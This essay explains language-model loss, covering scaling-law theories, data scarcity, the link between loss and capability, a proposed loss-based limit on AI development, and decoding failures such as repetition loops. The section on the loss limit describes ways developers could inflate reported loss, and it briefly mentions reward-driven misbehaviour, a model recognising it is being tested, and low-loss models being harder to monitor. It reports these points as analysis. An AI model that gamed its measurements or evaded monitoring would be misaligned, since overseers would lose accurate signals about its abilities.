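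The evidence for this is mixed. For the original Chinchilla formula, the predicted exponent for data is 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. For the corrected formula, the prediction is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, which is larger than the exponent for size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

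Michaud and colleagues also built an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it fell gradually. To explain this, Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

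Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start instead from how far back a model can find useful clues. A word says something about the words that follow it, but less and less with distance. In a small sample of text, a weak link between distant words is indistinguishable from coincidence. With more text the coincidences average out, so the model can use clues from further back. The theory uses two measurements:

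- The strength of the link between words *n* tokens apart falls as 1/*n*<sup>β</sup>. Random noise in a sample of D tokens falls as 1/√D, so the longest usable distance grows as D<sup>1/(2β)</sup>.
- With *n* tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token is above its minimum by an amount proportional to 1/*n*<sup>γ</sup>.

Substituting the first into the second gives an exponent for data of γ/(2β). In a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of models trained on different amounts of the text, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any constants to fit those losses. They needed trained models to estimate γ, but several kinds of network gave similar values. The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, so the theory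 is untested at the scale of current models. It also doesn't address the number of parameters.

Both theories derive the power law from patterns in the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) does the same, starting from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and many are rare. But such patterns may not be necessary. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in models trained on random walks through networks of points, even though the data had no obvious power law.

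### How much text is there?

The Chinchilla formula assumes that developers can always get more new text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people. They estimated that search engines index about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

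Much of that text is poor. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 percent is good enough to train on, and that repeating it during training can yield up to five times as much value. These assumptions give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where several of them work, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a lower estimate of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for high-quality web text. The two estimates are closer than they seem, since 10 to 40 percent of 510 trillion is 51 to 204 trillion before any repetition.

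Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, if training sets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a training set of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to nearly 60 trillion in 2026. Published training sets have grown more slowly. The largest *K2-Horizon* collection has 22 trillion tokens, and a good part of the K2 Team's data is synthetic. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so some may have larger ones.

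### Training when text is scarce

The simplest response to a shortage is to reuse the same text. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition could make up for as much as 75 percent less text. But each further pass adds less, and they estimated that even unlimited repetition helps only as much as having 3 to 15 times the original text. They modified the Chinchilla formula by replacing D with an effective amount of text that levels off as text is repeated. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes the value of repetition under this law as decaying rapidly.

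Too much repetition can also do harm, because the model starts to memorise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this to the formula. Under the revised formula, another pass over the data raises the loss past a certain point, and the computation is better used for more parameters. Strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70 percent.

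*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) argues that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form when data is scarce. For a training set of 1,000 tokens, its data term alone adds 59 nats to the predicted loss, but even an untrained K2-Horizon model has a loss of only about 12.43 nats. The formula also leaves out memorisation and counts repeated tokens as new. In Bryant's replacement, the predicted loss levels off at that of an untrained model as data becomes scarcer. The replacement can also include the price of data. As text gets more expensive, the best plan shifts towards using less of it and making more passes over it.

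Some researchers now treat computation as unlimited and ask how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) frames the problem this way, leaving developers free to add parameters, passes over the text or stronger protection against memorising. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares methods by the loss they would eventually approach. It averages the predictions of several models and also finds that a model can help train a better one by generating text for it. The better model is newly initialised, so it can learn from these samples even though they wouldn't change the original model on average. Other groups change the prediction task, for example by training diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens.

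### Abilities hidden in an average

None of these formulas predicts which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Learning a rare skill, such as factoring 8,051, may lower the average loss by only about a millionth of a nat. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a training run with different random numbers changes the loss by about 0.02 nats, or roughly 20,000 times as much.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warned that a smooth fall in the loss could hide qualitative changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies produced it. Two models could both have a loss of 1.94 when only one of them can add four-digit numbers, and a formula that predicts the loss would fit both equally well.

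## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Among models with similar post-training, the one with the lower loss is usually more capable. When models differ in post-training, the one with the lower loss can be less capable. For years researchers could test this only on open models, because the largest companies kept their losses secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the losses of their base models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.

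### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence of a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, trained on a very large amount of data. Pachocki attributes surprising new abilities mainly to better compression, and so thinks developers should track the loss closely.

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 is equivalent to 47 percent. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the whole file about 10<sup>100</sup> times more probable.

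According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki attributes the first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and predicts further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what those abilities will be. OpenAI also noticed the link to mathematics only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

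It is also hard to judge how large a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would be, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. If the entropy is 0.6 nats, the drop would remove more than a third of the model's remaining error; if it is 0.3, about an eighth.

The curve steepens sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models on OpenAI's chart for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

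The factor of seven depends heavily on a few models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, had already reached 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026. Counting only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Astra, the loss fell by about 0.017 a year between the first two and about 0.066 a year between the last two. By this measure, the fall became about four times as fast, and some of the steep drop in 2026 was OpenAI's newer models catching up with GPT-4.5.

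### Models with the same loss and different scores

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on development.

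Kaplan's first objection is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. To show the effect, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the post:

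| Model | Base model's loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

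(Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the companies mean little. Their losses aren't comparable at all, because, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, each company uses its own test data and its own units.)

In the clearest case, GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the original index, with an uncertainty range that spans about seven points, so a 22-point gap is far too large to be noise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. The losses of GPT-4o and o1 are so close that the two may well share a base model.

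Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than o3's base model did, but scored 12 points lower. A developer that refused to train models with a loss below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Part of the reason is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token straight away. After "8,051 =", a base model has to predict the factors at once, while a reasoning model can first try dividing by 3, 7, 11 and so on until it reaches 83. Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

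Loss was a better guide to capability before reasoning models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted many models' average benchmark scores against how well they compressed text, and the points lay close to a straight line. The same was true within each of three areas of ability. The paper came out a few months before o1, when developers used much less reinforcement learning to train their models.

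Large falls in loss have still come with large gains in capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 27 points higher than o3, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 39 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But post-training also improved a great deal over the same period, so we can't tell from these pairs how much of the gain came from better prediction. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in its loss did, so a given drop in loss doesn't seem to raise the score by a fixed number of points.

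### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

One way to separate the two effects is to compare many models whose base models are public. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this in November 2026 with 19 open reasoning models. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The study then fitted a simple formula:

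score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

If two models' base models predict text equally well, the constant *c* is the expected advantage of the one released a year later. Ivanov estimates *c* at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with a fixed loss improved about 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

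Loss and release date together explain 90 percent of the variance in the scores. The sample ranges from small models to very large ones, so almost any measure that tracks size would separate them fairly well, which makes the close fit less impressive. The figure also doesn't show how well loss alone would predict the scores.

Better post-training probably explains most of the 6.9 points. A developer in 2026 could get higher benchmark scores from a base model no better than one from 2025 by using more reinforcement learning, better demonstrations and longer reasoning. But *c* includes the effect of everything that changed over time apart from the loss. It would also rise if benchmark questions leaked into later training data, or if base models improved in ways that the loss on Ivanov's test text doesn't reflect.

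Pretraining also didn't necessarily produce the other half on its own. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. If so, pretraining and post-training multiply each other's value, and the same reinforcement learning could achieve more with a better base model. A formula that only adds the effects of loss and date can't represent this interaction.

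Ivanov's estimate may also miss the largest gains from post-training. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the sample leaves out the gains from turning ordinary assistants into reasoning models. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about 11 months and gained 22 points at almost the same loss. At 6.9 points a year, that would have taken more than three years. If another such method appeared, progress at a fixed loss could be much faster than Ivanov estimates. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, whose developers have far more computing power to put into post-training.

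Capability scores have limits too, because some of the gains at a fixed loss may be gains on the kinds of task that developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more reasoning tokens and more computation per answer within the same few months, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

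### Why equal losses can hide different abilities

Two models with the same loss can differ even without post-training. Suppose two base models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 every time. The second gives it 0.99 on eight questions and 0.081 on the other two.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each question | 0.51 on all ten | 0.01 on eight, 2.51 on two |
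| Average loss | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Correct, if the model picks the likelier answer | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The first model is always right but unsure, and the second is usually right but occasionally very wrong, yet they have the same loss. If the second model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.081 on the two questions it gets wrong, it would have the lower loss but still get only eight right.

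The average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict better. Two models could each lower their average loss on a page of code by 0.01 nats per token, one by learning a company's naming habits and the other by learning to spot when a loop runs once too often, but only the second improvement would be much use for finding bugs.

In an experiment with filtered web text, Penedo and colleagues trained two models that were identical except for their training data. The model trained on educational pages did better on exam questions but worse at predicting Reddit text. Anyone who judged the two by their loss on Reddit would have picked the one with the lower exam scores.

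The loss is still useful for comparing base models. When a developer makes a model larger and keeps the data and methods roughly the same, the larger model will usually predict both hard and easy tokens better. A lower loss is a less reliable sign of capability when the developer changes the training data, because the model can then improve on one kind of text while getting worse on another.

### Is the fall in loss real?

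Critics have also questioned the measurements themselves, including the effect of tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token without making the models better. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, defending OpenAI's post, replied that correcting for this isn't difficult. They are right for practical purposes, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the problem.

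Tokenizers can distort a single company's curve too. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token is equivalent to 0.859 per GPT-4 token. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4 that the chart doesn't show. Correcting for this would make the early part of the curve steeper and the acceleration in 2026 less dramatic.

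The later fall is much harder to explain this way. A new tokenizer alone could lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 only by splitting the same code into about 19 percent more tokens. Developers normally try to use fewer tokens, because each extra one requires more computation.

The choice of test text is a more serious concern. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures the loss on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they would improve on OpenAI's test faster than at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that such an artefact explains the shape of the curve, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

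Ivanov's study offers a partial answer. It measured the loss on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), each made up of three datasets. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of mixture. Losses on single datasets agreed less well, which is a reason to be careful with a small test set from one company's codebase. The study covered only open models, so it can't rule out that extra code in OpenAI's training data steepened OpenAI's curve.

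Anthropic's curve provides some independent support. The two companies' absolute losses aren't comparable, but percentage changes don't depend on the units. OpenAI's loss fell by 19 percent, from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for its internal model of November 2026. Anthropic's loss also fell by 19 percent, from 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after GPT-4o, to 0.225 for its own internal model of November 2026. Both curves were fairly flat until 2025 and steep in 2026. The close match in percentages is partly luck, because the two test sets have different and unknown entropies. Still, unrelated measurement errors are unlikely to have produced the same shape at two companies with different data and tokenizers.

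A broader test set, with the loss reported separately for each kind of text, could show whether a model had improved everywhere or mostly on code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures the loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, including the 100 most popular communities on Reddit. They wanted to avoid assuming that a model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on others.

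The last concern about measurement is contamination, the presence of test text in the training data. OpenAI's code is private, so copies of it are unlikely to turn up in text from the web. However, programmers reuse functions and conventions throughout a codebase, so a model trained on other parts of it would have an advantage on the held-out part. Ivanov used only text that appeared after the training-data cutoffs of all 19 models. This is a stronger safeguard, but the test text has to be replaced as new models come out. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so someone has to rerun the older models each time.

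### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed milestone. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but other ways of slowing development would be better. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because post-training would continue. Kaplan worries that developers would respond by doing much more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, where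 a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger base models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. However, OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's abilities. The companies have not agreed on any threshold.

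A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. Kaplan, Ivanov, and Larsen and colleagues all raise this problem, and the last two use nearly the same example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text that contains one. A developer could also inflate the loss without making it infinite. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The loss on each would be 69 nats, which adds about 0.07 to the average. The developer of a model with a true loss of 0.70 could then report 0.77, hiding more than five months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

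According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists less obvious methods of raising the loss. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other goals to the training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from the format of the training text. Each could raise the loss without making the finished model worse. These methods also cost the developer little, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a worse capability score, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

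Davidmanheim accepts that sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate. How well a limit worked would therefore depend on what outsiders could inspect. An auditor who saw the loss on every token would immediately catch the trick with the letter Z, because a tenth of a percent of the tokens would account for about a tenth of the total loss. Ending pretraining before the learning rate had come down would be much harder to catch, because it raises the loss a little on nearly every token, just as a slightly weaker model would.

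## Why is the most probable text often poor text?

The text that a language model gives the highest probability is often blank, or repeats one phrase over and over. This can happen even when the model's loss is low, because a lower loss only means that the model gives more probability to text people really wrote. It doesn't guarantee that the most probable text is good.

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. After training, the parameters are fixed, and generating text requires a rule for choosing it, called a decoding rule. One possible rule is to look for the mode, the single text to which the model gives the highest probability. But the training loss measures only the probability of real text, so the mode may be a text nobody would write.

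### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Take the earlier coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and suppose someone tosses it 100 times. Heads is the likelier result on every toss, so the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It almost never happens:

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of them all together | Average loss per toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
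| 100 | 3.2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1 | 3.2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.357 |
| 80 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.8% | 0.526 |
| 70 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−27</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8.7% | 0.611 |
| 60 | 6.2 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.8% | 0.696 |

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, any particular sequence of 100 flips with exactly 70 heads is about 100 billion times less probable than 100 heads in a row. But there are so many sequences with 70 heads that one of them turns up about once in every 12 sets of 100 flips.

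The average loss of a sequence with 70 heads is 0.611 nats, which is the coin's entropy. The typical set is all sequences whose average loss is within some small distance of the entropy. If that distance is 0.085 nats, the set contains every sequence with 60 to 80 heads. These are less than 3 percent of all possible sequences, but they have about 98 percent of the probability. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar coin to explain that this share approaches 100 percent as sequences get longer. The sequence of 100 heads is outside the typical set because its loss is too low.

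Ordinary text also mixes predictable tokens with surprising ones. The museum label about the nurse from Tupelo contains a town and two dates that no reader could have guessed, and visitors would learn almost nothing from a label without such details. Once the dates are known, however, only "42" is right for her age, so the most likely token is also the best one. The most probable continuation is therefore a worse guide when there are more acceptable ways to continue.

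### Translations with no words in them

Finding the most probable text is hard because there are too many possible texts to check. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but it can miss the most probable text because a likely first word may lead only to unlikely continuations. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts, often about ten. At each step, it extends each one by a token and keeps the most probable results.

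Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon any unfinished translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model trained to translate into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better:

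| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable one.

An empty translation can be the most probable one even when its probability is low. It consists of a single token, the one that marks the end of the text. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, and gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.6. A good translation of ten tokens has a probability of 0.006, far higher than that of the empty one. A good translation of 20 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, so the empty one is more probable, although a random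 draw would produce it only once in 10,000 attempts. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne thought the model had failed to learn that a translation should convey the whole sentence. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. They imagine a scientific paper with 2<sup>100</sup> equally good abstracts, and training data in which a small share of the examples contain one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>. If even one example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is far more probable than any good abstract, and a perfect model has to reproduce those probabilities. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad outputs would have to make up a third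 of the data before one became the most probable output.

They also ran exact search on larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the most probable output was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further on conversations or instructions, the figures were 7.7 and 16 percent. When the base model's most probable output was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, which fits the argument about the number of good outputs.

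Much of the trouble comes from comparing texts of different lengths. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, and the results were nearly always fluent when the length allowed a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human translation on about half of their test set, and it scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0.

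### Repetition and the likelihood trap

In longer, more open-ended writing, the usual problem is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 held-out web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured the perplexity of each continuation under GPT-2 itself, and how often the text ended with a phrase repeated at least three times in a row:

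| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Drawn at random from the full probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |

When a language model was given a story about unicorns in the Andes to continue, beam search, which looks for high-probability text, produced the name of a Mexican university and repeated it until the sample ended. Random sampling avoided loops but produced nonsense, such as a "Bolivian linguistic thing". Human writing is less repetitive than the beam search output and more coherent than the random samples.

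Loops also strengthen as they continue, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for nearly every phrase they tried. It may even be good prediction, since some web pages repeat one line hundreds of times, and a reader who had seen three repetitions would also expect a fourth.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality changes between these extremes. They chose 100 continuations with widely varying probabilities under GPT-2 and had crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, which is a loss of about 1.9 nats per token for their 30-token continuations, and then fell. They called this fall in quality at the highest probabilities the likelihood trap. For example, given a sentence about a company's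 phone menu, a continuation with a log-probability of −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt.

One hundred continuations from one model are too few to locate the turning point precisely, and Zhang and colleagues found that the range of probabilities varied from prompt to prompt. Fewer than 0.5 percent of random draws had a log probability above −58, so the problem mostly affects methods that search for high-probability text.

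### Do current models still have this problem?

Current models still loop when they nearly always output the most likely token. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token run appeared at least 20 times. With little randomness in the choice of tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of responses, and one with 32 billion from the same family looped in 37 percent. Harder problems caused more loops. Several ordinary instruction-following models looped very little, so post-training and size both seem to matter. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still frequently produce repetitive text with a dull vocabulary in open-ended writing.

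Developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, according to Aboulalaâ's *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) says it remains common in translation and cites findings that quality falls when the search keeps too many partial texts. The decoding survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) attributes the difference between conversation and translation to how predictable the length of the output is.

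High probability may be more useful for problems with a definite answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) drew whole solutions from a base model using a method meant to favour more probable ones, and matched a leading reinforcement learning method without further training. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such samplers don't draw solutions with the intended probabilities. Training a model to match those probabilities directly brought only modest gains, which varied by model, and sometimes made outputs the wrong length. Generating several solutions and selecting the best did at least as well. Favouring probable solutions can therefore help, probably because it helps select good ones, but there is little reason to favour them as strongly as possible.

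### Why a limited model gives probability to bad text

Because the KL divergence is asymmetric, missing something people write costs a model far more than allowing something they don't. Suppose a prompt has two good continuations, each with a true probability of 0.5, and one bad continuation that never occurs:

| Model | First good text | Second good text | Bad text | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
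| Slightly careless | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Writes nonsense half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Almost always writes the first text | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.76 |

The last model never writes anything bad, yet it has by far the highest loss. A user who wanted one good answer would choose it over the second model. Researchers call this property of the KL divergence mass-covering, because a model lowers its loss by giving some probability to everything that might occur.

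A perfect model would give the bad text no probability, so the asymmetry matters only because real models are imperfect. Holtzman and colleagues' table suggests that GPT-2's probabilities were wrong. If they had been right, its random samples would have had about the same perplexity as human text, because both would have come from the same distribution. Instead, the samples had a perplexity of 22.73 and the human text had a perplexity of 12.38.

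Pipis and colleagues show how the same hedging can lead to loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70 percent of the training examples take the correct next step and 30 percent go back to the beginning. A model that can't tell the correct step from four others has the lowest loss if it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back then has the highest probability, 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial path-finding task of this kind with five routes. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, while choosing a route at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

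### Repairs to the decoding rule

Random sampling avoids the most probable text but sometimes picks an implausible token. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each step. The chance of avoiding them all for 500 tokens is then 0.97<sup>500</sup>, or about one in four million, and each one picked becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. Most decoding rules therefore change the probabilities before sampling.

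**Temperature** divides every score by a number *T* before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Values of *T* above 1 make the probabilities more equal. At any positive *T*, every token keeps a nonzero probability.

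**Top-p sampling**, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the textbook illustration, the most likely tokens after "So long and thanks for" are "all" (.44), "the" (.33), "your" (.15) and "that" (.08). With *p* = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three, which total .92, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If "all" had a probability of .95, the rule would keep only "all". An older rule, top-k, keeps the same number of tokens at every step, which is too many when the next word is obvious and too few when hundreds of words are plausible.

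**Typical sampling** applies the idea of the typical set to each token. Meister and colleagues' rule calculates the entropy of the next token and keeps the tokens whose loss is closest to it, until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the same illustration, the entropy is 1.21 nats. The loss of "the" (1.11) is closer to this than the loss of "all" (0.82), so the rule selects "the" first. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps only "the" and drops "all", the most likely token. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the same three tokens as top-p.

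In Holtzman and colleagues' test, top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95 gave a perplexity of 13.13 and repetitive loops in 0.36 percent of texts, both close to the figures for human-written text. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 38,000 paired ratings to compare sampling rules at equal levels of variety, and found that the rules differed little when variety was high and that top-p did best when variety was low. The advantage of typical sampling is less clear, since its best average rating in Meister and colleagues' story-writing test was 4.15, against 4.13 for top-p, with a standard error of 0.02 for each.

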